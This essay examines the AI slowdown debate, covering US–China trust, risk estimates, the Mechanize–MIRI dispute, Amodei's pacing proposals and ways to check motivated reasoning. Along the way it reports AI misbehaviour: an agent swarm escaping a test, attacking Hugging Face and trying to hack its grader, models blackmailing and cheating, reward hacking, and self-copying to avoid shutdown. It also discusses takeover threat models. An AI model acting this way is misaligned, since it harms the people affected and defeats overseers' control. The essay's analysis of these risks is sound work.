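China's trade record gives some idea of how it treats promises to Washington. By November 2026 it was on track to meet its soybean pledge for the year but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised. Shipments of rare earths, minerals that many industries need, were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, as saying that the Chinese had learned not to "fulfil their side of a promise all at once". Holding something back gives them leverage if Washington takes a harder line.

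Washington was taking a harder line, and a new rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. Each government could therefore see its own delays as caution and the other's as bad faith.

The trade record may not carry over to AI. Farm purchases are easy bargaining chips, whereas a government that feared losing control of AI would have its own reasons to keep a safety agreement. But AI is also harder to agree on. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that the two sides may want to start with something relatively easy, like farm trade. Farm purchases are also easy to verify, and China still fell short of what it promised, so it might well break AI commitments that it could easily violate in secret.

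Neither government has announced any way of checking what the other does with AI. The military agreement would be especially hard to verify, because a weapon looks the same from outside whether a person or a program gives the order to fire. Limits on training large models would be easier to verify, since training takes many chips and a lot of electricity. But smugglers have already brought many restricted chips into China despite American efforts to stop them. Inspectors with a right to enter buildings would do better than customs officers, but how much better is uncertain. The two governments have hardly begun to discuss inspection, yet campaigners for a pause are tempted to assume that it would work, and their opponents that it couldn't.

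### How Chinese state media read the American debate

The September 2026 Global Times article that grouped Amodei with his American opponents also questioned AI companies' motives for wanting a slowdown. Qi quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that companies losing their lead wanted everyone else to slow down "while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI "a packaged narrative for capital to protect its own interests". A Foreign Ministry spokesman criticised "fear-mongering" when asked about the slowdown.

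The article is right that Amodei combined his proposal with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, both aimed at China. But it leaves out campaigners like Sanders and Tegmark, who want American companies to stop and have no lead to protect. It also treats the danger as a pretext, although China's own security minister warned about AI that same week and Xi urged safeguards at the White House eight days after the article appeared. If the risk Chinese leaders describe is real, Americans who warn of the same risk are not inventing it.

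Chinese commentary also sees fear behind opposite American actions, including restrictions on China, negotiations with it, and companies' offers to slow down. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks on AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Liu and Widder report that Xinhua's website had earlier described the export controls as an attempt to strangle Chinese industry, and said DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that they could work. Ma's prediction that no company will actually slow down is at least testable, since an American lab would prove him wrong if it delayed a profitable model while its rivals carried on.

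The state-owned press has a stake in this reading, since China wants the chip controls lifted and benefits if they seem malicious. Ordinary Chinese readers don't always share the official view. Engineers on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, for example, cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on Nvidia's CUDA software.

An American who wants a slowdown may treat Xi's remarks as sincere and Global Times as propaganda, and one who wants to race may do the opposite. Neither source reliably shows what Chinese officials privately think. But if those officials believe that an American slowdown is a trap, they will be more reluctant to join one, however much they fear losing control of AI.

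## Estimates of the risk of losing control of AI

Estimates of this risk differ far more than estimates of China's progress. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. In a January 2026 discussion of the essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Vasco Grilo, a regular writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated a chance below 0.001 percent that a single person or AI would gain more power than everyone else combined within ten years.

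The two figures differ by a factor of at least ten thousand. Grilo's excludes a takeover by many AIs acting together, which may explain part of the gap. The choice of comparison probably explains most of the rest. Grilo compared a future AI with Elon Musk, whose fortune equals about half a percent of the value of all listed companies. Tristan Katz, another member of the forum, compared it with *Homo sapiens*, which had no great power over other species until a gain in intelligence let it spread across the planet. Neither comparison is absurd, and there is no record of past cases to help choose between them.

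### Where a preference can enter

A forecast of losing control depends heavily on how fast AI's abilities rise. It suits companies to predict a gradual rise, in which each system is only a little stronger than one already tested, and it suits campaigners to predict sudden jumps. But companies also need investors to expect rapid progress, so the forecast that suits them best is progress fast enough to justify the spending and slow enough to supervise. Amodei (2026) departed from that forecast in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors.

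Estimating the risk also involves guessing whether problems will appear early enough to fix. It suits companies to expect small early failures that they can correct. It suits campaigners to say either that a dangerous AI will hide until it is too strong to stop, or that the warning has already come. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so a company could call the incident a small failure that it could learn from. Amodei interpreted it much as a campaigner would, fearing that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of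 dollars of damage.

When a model cheats or blackmails someone, a company can call the behaviour a bug that the next version will fix, and a campaigner can call it a sign of what stronger versions will do. When a model behaves well, the company credits its training, while the campaigner suspects that the model has only learned to appear well behaved.

Each side also wants the other to carry the burden of proof. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine. He may be right, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't make disaster likely. A company makes the opposite mistake if it concludes that the danger is small because nobody has demonstrated it. In the earlier example, a pause was worthwhile if the chance of losing control was above 2 percent, and the lack of proof on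 either side doesn't establish whether it is.

No leading AI developer has stopped development, so nobody knows what would happen if one did. A company that wants to continue can say that a less careful rival would take its place, while campaigners for a halt can say that rivals would stop too or that governments would start to take the risk seriously.

A small bias on each of these questions can greatly change the final estimate, because an analyst multiplies the answers. Suppose that disaster requires four things: abilities outrun testing, people get no warning they act on, good behaviour learned in training fails in stronger systems, and no developer holds back. If each has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of disaster is about 6 percent. At 70 percent each it is 24 percent, and at 90 percent each it is 66 percent. Which outcome the analyst breaks into steps matters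 just as much. If the analyst instead lists four things that must all go right and gives each the same 70 percent, the chance of safety is 24 percent and the chance of disaster is 76 percent.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Experts do seem to disagree at these points. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests said about AI's risks in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which ran from 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, fill in premises the guest had left unsaid, and sort the premises into five types: present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and values. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 combined their answers.

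The models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about extinction and similar dangers. They paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and judged that 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs were contradictory. Then they looked for the premises where each pair first diverged.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
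| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

One pair was Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether well-behaved AIs could contain a failure.

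Most of the guests were people one host wanted to interview, and most never responded to each other. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but their check did not cover how the disagreements were sorted into types. Still, an earlier project in which opposing experts talked for months reached a similar conclusion.

This result is hardly evidence against motivated reasoning. Kunda found that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, and a biased forecast is much easier to justify than a biased account of present facts. So motivated reasoners should agree on most facts and disagree about the future. Honest people should do the same, because the evidence doesn't settle what will happen. Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do. Their result shows where bias could affect people's views, and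 it counts against the cruder idea that one side denies the facts.

The models are weaker evidence that values hardly matter. Someone who hates the idea of a pause may doubt the danger for that reason (solution aversion), and this would appear in the models as a disagreement about forecasts. Matthew Barnett, who wants AI to advance faster, wrote in the comments on Grace (2025), *Winning the power to lose*, that his disagreements with others "often come down to values and not just facts". He asked how bad it would be to delay medicines that could save people's ageing parents. Another commenter, Logan Riggs, calculated that since about 1 percent of people die each year, if AI would end those deaths, a year's delay is justified only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. A third commenter pointed out that this counts only people alive today, and Riggs agreed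 that a far smaller cut would justify the delay if future generations were counted.

### Mechanize and MIRI

Barnett is also a founder of Mechanize, a company that hopes eventually "to enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, November 2025) attacked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book predicts that current training methods will produce AIs with alien goals, and that once these AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

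Barnett and his co-founders object that nothing seen today could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its makers repeatedly trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and his co-founders reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, and that although the cookies might be poisoned, nobody should think so without specific evidence.

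When *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* reached the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, the discussion immediately turned to money. Nick Laing found it hard to read the essay in good faith because its writers were running a company to speed up AI. Yarrow Bouchard answered that the same reasoning applied to Yudkowsky and Soares. Bouchard noted that MIRI paid them $600,000 and $235,000 a year respectively, that its donors would probably leave if the two announced that extinction was very unlikely, and that their experience would be hard to use in other jobs.

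Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, replied that these sums were unremarkable in AI. A researcher on OpenAI's safety team started at $310,000 to $460,000 plus shares, and Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Another commenter noted that Soares had been an engineer at Microsoft and Google and could earn more by returning to industry. This argument is weaker for Yudkowsky, who has spent his whole career on this subject, and commenters disagreed about how much he could earn elsewhere. But Barnett thought Yudkowsky could easily earn as much elsewhere, and admitted that he himself had far more money at stake.

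Both men also held their views before the money came. Barnett had argued against pausing AI since at least 2023 and says he had no plan to start a company until shortly before he did. Yudkowsky wrote that in 2001 he told MIRI's main funder, who had been funding efforts to speed up AI, that alignment might be a problem. He changed the institute's mission again in the early 2020s, when he decided the technical work would not be finished in time. He also described a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, meant partly to leave him free to change his mind.

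All this suggests that nobody bought their opinions, but it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. As the commenter Nick K. observed, Barnett's history is better evidence against deception than against motivated reasoning, since people will give up a lot to keep a consistent story about themselves. Yudkowsky has two decades of warnings to stay consistent with. Bouchard had brought up the salaries only to show how easily anyone can make such accusations, and a week later regretted that only one comment had addressed the substance of the essay.

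The complaint about testing is partly right. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and cheating on coding tasks, as what their theory predicts. If such misbehaviour supports the theory, good behaviour must count against it, though it can count for less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generation of models has a 30 percent chance of such misbehaviour if its goals are alien and a 10 percent chance if they are not. Seeing misbehaviour would then triple the odds of alien goals, while seeing none would multiply them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore call good behaviour weak evidence, but four independent generations of well-behaved models would cut the odds by almost two-thirds. Their best answer is that models trained in similar ways are not independent.

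Mechanize's founders have a similar problem. They say that all six kinds of misbehaviour are human, not alien, but people have done almost every bad thing an AI could do, so it is hard to imagine misbehaviour they could not call human. Even if they are right, that is not very reassuring, because, as Katz pointed out, a person who became superintelligent would also be dangerous simply by wanting different things from everyone else. Anyone who expects AI agents to be as capable as MIRI does, but to stay obedient, makes much the same predictions as MIRI until those agents are strong enough to resist correction, so neither forecast is easy to test before then.

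MIRI doesn't deserve much credit for foreseeing that AI systems would game their instructions, because a published example dates from 1998. A commenter under the forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay found the paper, in which researchers rewarded a program for steering a simulated bicycle toward a goal but forgot to penalise it for steering away. The program rode in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly.

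The two sides also disagree about whether training resembles evolution. Evolution selected people for having children, yet they came to love ice cream, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce equally surprising desires. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can only change genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network and so controls the result more closely. A commenter replied that developers don't set those connections by hand, but write a short rule for scoring answers and updating the network, which is simple enough that it could fit in DNA. Developers also choose the training examples, which gives them more influence than the commenter acknowledges, but a model learns least from them about the situations MIRI worries about, which are unlike any it has seen.

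The most important disagreement is over how much practice people will get at controlling AI before it could take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people get "one try", because engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to take over, and the methods must then work on one that could. Barnett and his co-founders expect a long middle period in which AIs are about as powerful as Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They say the faults of such AIs would become apparent while people could still correct them. They add that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI found problems and patched them.

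This is a good argument if the middle period lasts for years and the AIs in it don't hide their faults. It is weaker if the period lasts for weeks, so Amodei's report of much faster progress in 2026 counts against it. The Hugging Face attack partly supports the argument, because the agents showed their fault while they were still weak enough to stop, as Mechanize's founders would hope. But the agents were also among the most capable systems yet built, and patching earlier models had not prevented the attack.

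### Whether a careful developer should lead

Amodei shares much of the fear but builds AI anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that several companies can build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, and that the danger depends on how they build it. He argues that a careful company that succeeds can publish its safety methods and attract the best staff, and that its rivals will copy it to keep up. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

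He concedes that it works best for the company in front and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". So the argument holds only if the good example outweighs the extra speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe without Anthropic would be 20 percent. If Anthropic's example cuts that by a quarter, to 15 percent, but its competition raises the chance by a third by making everyone hurry, the chance is back to 20 percent.

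There is some evidence that Anthropic sets a good example for its competitors. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, roughly the access its employees have. Reece (2026) reported in *Pacing the frontier* that within hours Sam Altman called this "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. But nobody can measure how much Anthropic has sped up OpenAI and Google, because nobody knows how fast they would have gone without Anthropic competing with them.

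Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei admits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also says that Amodei "has to take this position" that good choices can make the risks very small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Having a motive for this belief doesn't make it false. The founder of a company like Anthropic would want to think that careful engineering could make AI safe, but thinking so would also lead someone to found such a company in the first place.

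Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade him, which weakens the promise. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks the evidence already points to a much harder problem. He believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then seek an agreement. If China raced anyway, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Like Amodei, he is defending an earlier position, and his fallback is closer to Amodei's policy than their dispute suggests.

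### A slowdown no longer than the lead

In September, Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators in every leading lab, having companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and coordinating with China as far as possible. He thought that pausing had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones, and he compared it to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He believed the models were now worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

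This change of mind was convenient for Anthropic, which was behind OpenAI in 2023 and ahead of it by 2026. But Amodei pointed to two new developments, the faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, and readers can weigh both without trusting him.

Amodei's treatment of China is harder to defend. He argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as they led, because a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, argues in *The Race to What?* (2026) that Amodei contradicts himself. He says that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes when discussing China that it will obey whichever government owns it. Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a "lead" means when one country may have the best model and the other the most robots. He also shares Rendall and colleagues' worry that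 a large lead might tempt the other side to strike first.

The contradiction is less clear than Bauschard suggests. In the passage he quotes, Amodei addresses both possibilities. He says that Chinese projects will run the risk of losing control and that, "even if they avoid those risks", they could dominate democracies by force. His argument is weaker just before this, where he says that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks. The same essay describes the attack by OpenAI's agents and says that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If American companies are not reliably preventing loss of control, their lead protects against China but does much less to reduce the danger from AI itself.

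Amodei wants an extra year or two, but Asia Society put the American lead at only two or three months. His company, Anthropic, claimed in May that tighter chip controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but then his slowdown depends on the controls working as well as the company says they would. He also can't use the whole lead, because that would leave the two countries evenly matched, and he had warned in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk that almost nothing would then stop them from pushing on.

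Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, criticized Amodei's essay from the other side of the debate, arguing that its plan would help China. That would be true if America slowed by more than its lead, but Amodei had ruled that out. It would also be true if Americans overestimated the lead, which is easy to do when companies keep their best models private.

### Who gains from a slowdown

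Many critics thought Amodei's proposal served Anthropic. Trent wrote that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", and that Anthropic's real product was existential risk. A milder version of this criticism is that frightening claims make AI sound powerful and therefore valuable. But a company that puts the chance of killing everyone above 10 percent also invites governments to shut it down. And the researcher whose warning Hubinger endorsed had given up a job at Anthropic.

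Karpf (2026) makes a better case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, believes that Amodei is sincere but says that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and all the proposals would help it. For example, it wanted the government to require tests that it already carried out. That fits Karpf's suspicion, but a company that thought the tests essential would also adopt them first and then ask for a law, so the request does little to show whether safety or commercial ambition mattered more.

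Antitrust law is another reason for suspicion. It normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back a product, because such agreements usually harm customers. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination he wanted was "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. An agreement that reduced a real danger could still benefit customers, but the companies shouldn't be the only ones to judge whether it does.

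Karpf's criticism of the outside evaluators holds whatever Amodei's motives are. Bank supervisors have power because the government sends them, but Anthropic invited its evaluators and could presumably ask them to leave. Karpf also sees no good way to pay them. If they earn as much as Anthropic's employees, he expects the money to come from funders deeply invested in Anthropic. If they earn far less, he expects them to end up applying for jobs there. Kwa says METR pays senior researchers up to $450,000, close to the roughly $400,000 that Karpf cites for entry-level jobs at Anthropic. But the industry's top engineers earn many times more, and an evaluator who hoped to join them would have a reason to be agreeable.

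Proposals that could hurt Anthropic are more informative. In November Amodei said that the government should be able to block the release of new models, and even their training and internal use, if they posed an unacceptable risk. He also said that obeying a safety law should not protect companies from lawsuits and that states should mostly stay free to pass stricter rules. After that, Karpf's claim that every proposal benefits Anthropic was no longer true. However, a draft bill by Anthropic had leaked in October, and Mowshowitz thought it would have overridden so much state law that passing no bill might be as good (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Amodei may have listened to his critics, or the draft may have been a bargaining position.

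Anthropic replies to such charges by pointing to its record. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had supported regulation even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture the regulators. In November he wrote that it had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has no choice.

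The effects of the newest steps are easier to estimate. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to improve future models. It is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the offer amounts to slowing down to 85. Lifland's view of the waiting period is more favourable. His group's model suggests that, if Anthropic kept it up, it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly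 underestimates this. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants written into law would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

Investors did not seem to think that the voluntary steps would cost much. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, although one morning's price is poor evidence. A company might begin with a cheap experiment like this because it feared losing control of AI, or because it wanted to look responsible before Congress wrote a law.

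Altman and Musk risked less than Amodei. Musk's whole reply to the September essay was "Dario is right". Two days later Trump called the idea behind the essay a "sick conspiracy", and neither Altman nor Musk had defended it by 17 September, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). Amodei repeated his proposal in November and made it more specific, even though the president had attacked it and Anthropic had new shareholders to please.

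## Ways to check an argument for motivated reasoning

Knowing what Amodei or Huang stands to gain helps a reader decide what to examine more closely, but it can't show whether a slowdown would work. Checking the argument itself is more useful, and people can run most of these checks on their own reasoning too. Simply resolving to be fair does little to help. When Babcock and her colleagues warned participants in the motorcycle case about self-serving bias, the participants expected to find it in the other side.

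### Consider the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, repeated the death penalty experiment with new instructions. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They told others to ask at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The instruction to be objective did not reduce bias among supporters and opponents, but imagining the opposite result largely removed it. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had the same outcome. The two experiments had only 150 participants in total.

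The technique also helps with numbers. People's estimates drift toward whatever figure they heard last, which is a problem in a debate full of figures like "2027" and "10 percent". Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found in *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect* (2000) that car experts valuing a used car were less swayed by a suggested price if they first gave reasons why it might be wrong.

Looking for weaknesses in one's own case seems to reduce bias more than arguing the other side's. In their 1997 experiment with the motorcycle case, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked some participants to list the weaknesses of their own side before bargaining. The two sides' guesses about the judge's award then differed by about $4,700, compared with $21,800 without the list, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. The researchers had also tried having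 participants write an essay for the other side, which did not help. Similarly, after an hour's debate, the tournament debaters could name more of their opponents' arguments but had hardly changed their minds. So an analyst who wants tighter chip controls will probably learn more by asking how the case for them could fail than by writing Nvidia's case against them.

In *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI Policy*, Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, and Ball, a former White House adviser, debated whether the government should regulate advanced AI. Boeree then had each make the best case for the other's view and attack his own. Boeree calls the format experimental, and nobody has measured whether it changes minds.

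A person committed to a policy can defeat this check by listing only minor weaknesses. A pause campaigner might admit that a treaty would take a long time to write but never mention that China might cheat. Showing the list to an opponent and asking what is missing would quickly expose such omissions.

### Reverse the case

The instruction that worked in 1984 was to imagine that the same study method had produced the opposite result. Someone who dismisses the Hugging Face attack because it did little damage could ask whether they would also dismiss a small test in which AI agents behaved perfectly. Someone who thinks the attack proves the danger could ask how much a year without such attacks would have reassured them.

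In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a related check for policies, called the reversal test. If someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, the test is whether they think decreasing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is about the best available, and they should explain why. If they can't, they may simply prefer things as they are.

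A person who says that slowing AI by a year would be a disaster should also say whether speeding it up by a year would be very good. If both would be bad, today's pace must be nearly ideal. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because the pace depends on how much investors will spend and how many chips TSMC can make, and nobody chose it for safety.

One decent objection is that a quantity may be near its best level because something adjusted it, as evolution adjusted the human body, though this hardly applies to AI. Another is that even if a different pace would be better, changing to it may not be worth the trouble, since slowing down might need a treaty and speeding up might need subsidies.

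Bostrom and Ord designed a second version of their reversal test to account for the effort and risk of making a change. Adapted to AI, it might go like this. An earthquake in Taiwan is about to slow AI progress, and governments restore the old pace by paying for new chip factories elsewhere. Then the Taiwanese factories recover, so progress will run faster than before the earthquake unless the governments close the new ones. Someone who would have built the factories and would now leave them open objects to the effort or risk of speeding up AI, rather than to faster progress itself.

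The reversal test detects bias only in people who defend the present pace of AI development. People who want faster or slower development pass easily, however biased they are. The test is also easy to evade, because people can always find some difference between the two cases. It helps to ask whether they would have thought that difference important before they knew which side it favoured.

### Expect costs on your own side

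The economist Robin Hanson proposed shops that would sell products the government had banned. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that some poor, honest mother of five would go to one, buy a quack remedy for her arthritis, and die. He meant this as a statement of fact and was surprised when people took it as an argument for regulation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* distinguishes questions of fact from questions of policy. A question of fact, such as whether life arose by natural selection, has one true answer, so strong evidence should accumulate on one side. A policy has many consequences, and there is no reason to expect all of them to be good. A pause in AI development could prevent a catastrophe and also delay a cancer drug. Chip controls could hold back Chinese labs and also give Huawei a protected market. Someone who sees only benefits in a policy has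 probably stopped looking for its costs.

The same reasoning applies to the premises of an argument. The case for racing has six, on matters as different as China's intentions and the difficulty of controlling AI. Suppose the six were independent and an honest person were equally likely to accept or reject each one. Only one person in 64 would then accept all six. People choose policies partly because of such beliefs, so it is fairer to look only at those who favour racing. If people favour racing whenever they accept at least four of the premises, 22 of the 64 possible combinations lead to racing, and only one of those 22 includes all six. A debate in which most advocates of racing accept all six, and most opponents reject all six, is therefore suspicious.

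The premises are not fully independent, though. Someone who thinks superintelligence brings lasting dominance has good reason to expect cheating on a treaty, and someone who distrusts the Communist Party may do so for reasons that bear on several premises. Complete agreement therefore justifies a closer look but doesn't prove bias.

This check also doesn't measure how large a policy's downsides are. Someone who believes that AI will almost certainly kill everybody can admit every downside of a pause and still find the choice easy. Someone committed to a policy can also admit a trivial downside. An admission is more convincing if it names the downside that opponents care about most and quantifies it. Logan Riggs did this when he calculated how much danger a year's delay must remove to justify the deaths that better medicine might have prevented.

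### Fix thresholds beforehand

A person who writes down in advance what would change their mind will find it harder to reinterpret the result. In *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, the author asked Garrison Lovely for a criterion they could agree on while the matter was still uncertain. Lovely offered centralised state computing as his test and invited the author to suggest specific thresholds.

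The author offered none. Another commenter asked for moderately strong evidence that Chinese labs or the Party wanted AGI, and not just useful AI that kept up with the West. The author pointed to the quality of China's free models. But as the commenter said, a company can want excellent language models without believing in AGI, so the quality of the models couldn't settle the question.

The author was right, however, that a country could race without centralising anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a centralised state project has a 40 percent chance of appearing by the end of 2027 if Beijing is racing and a 4 percent chance if it isn't. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident that Beijing is racing should go up to 91 percent if the project appears, but down only to about 38 percent if it doesn't. The threshold would therefore be much better at confirming a race than at ruling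 one out. The two could have added another threshold that a decentralised race would probably cross, such as a sharp rise in state money for private labs that say they are building AGI.

Sticking to a threshold can be awkward. In a 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert thought there was an even chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released them. Keeping to the original wording matters even though many people would say the suspension met the spirit of the question, because forecasters who could decide afterwards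 what a question had meant could explain away almost any failed prediction.

The easiest way to cheat is to choose a threshold that nobody will ever cross, or that only secret information could show someone had crossed. Asking people in advance how likely they think each outcome is exposes this, because a threshold tests very little if its own author sees only a 1 percent chance of it being crossed.

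### Put opponents to work together

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree jointly design a test to decide between their views, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. This should make it harder for either side to pick a convenient test or explain the result away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes the best-known attempt to do this for AI risk.

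The institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptical about existential catastrophe from AI, and the other eleven were experts worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The participants read background material, talked online and by video, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

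| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

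The two groups barely converged, and many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of convergence. They also largely agreed about whether powerful AI was coming. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI, and that society would respond to the danger. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

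One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. It said that finding a decisive question would be surprising, because people who knew of one would probably already disagree less. However, the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views more than theory would. The attack on Hugging Face was a demonstration of that general kind, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

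Motivated reasoning may explain some of the remaining disagreement. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. This suggests that people were partly following their peers, though peers' opinions can also be real evidence. A reader of the results argued that the worried experts had more at stake, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster could go from 0.1 percent to 2 or 3 percent without losing much. That is plausible, but superforecasters also have a reputation to protect, largely for not being carried away by dramatic stories. The selection of participants also deserves suspicion, because staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned experts, and the institute chose both groups for their strong disagreement.

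The institute has since set up a much larger panel of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, who answer questions every month or so without having to persuade each other. In May and June 2026 it asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert said 2 percent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progressed rapidly. This gap suggests that some of the disagreement about danger is about how fast AI will progress, which will become clear sooner. The figures can't show that the sceptics of 2023 have changed their minds, because both the people and the definition of catastrophe are different.

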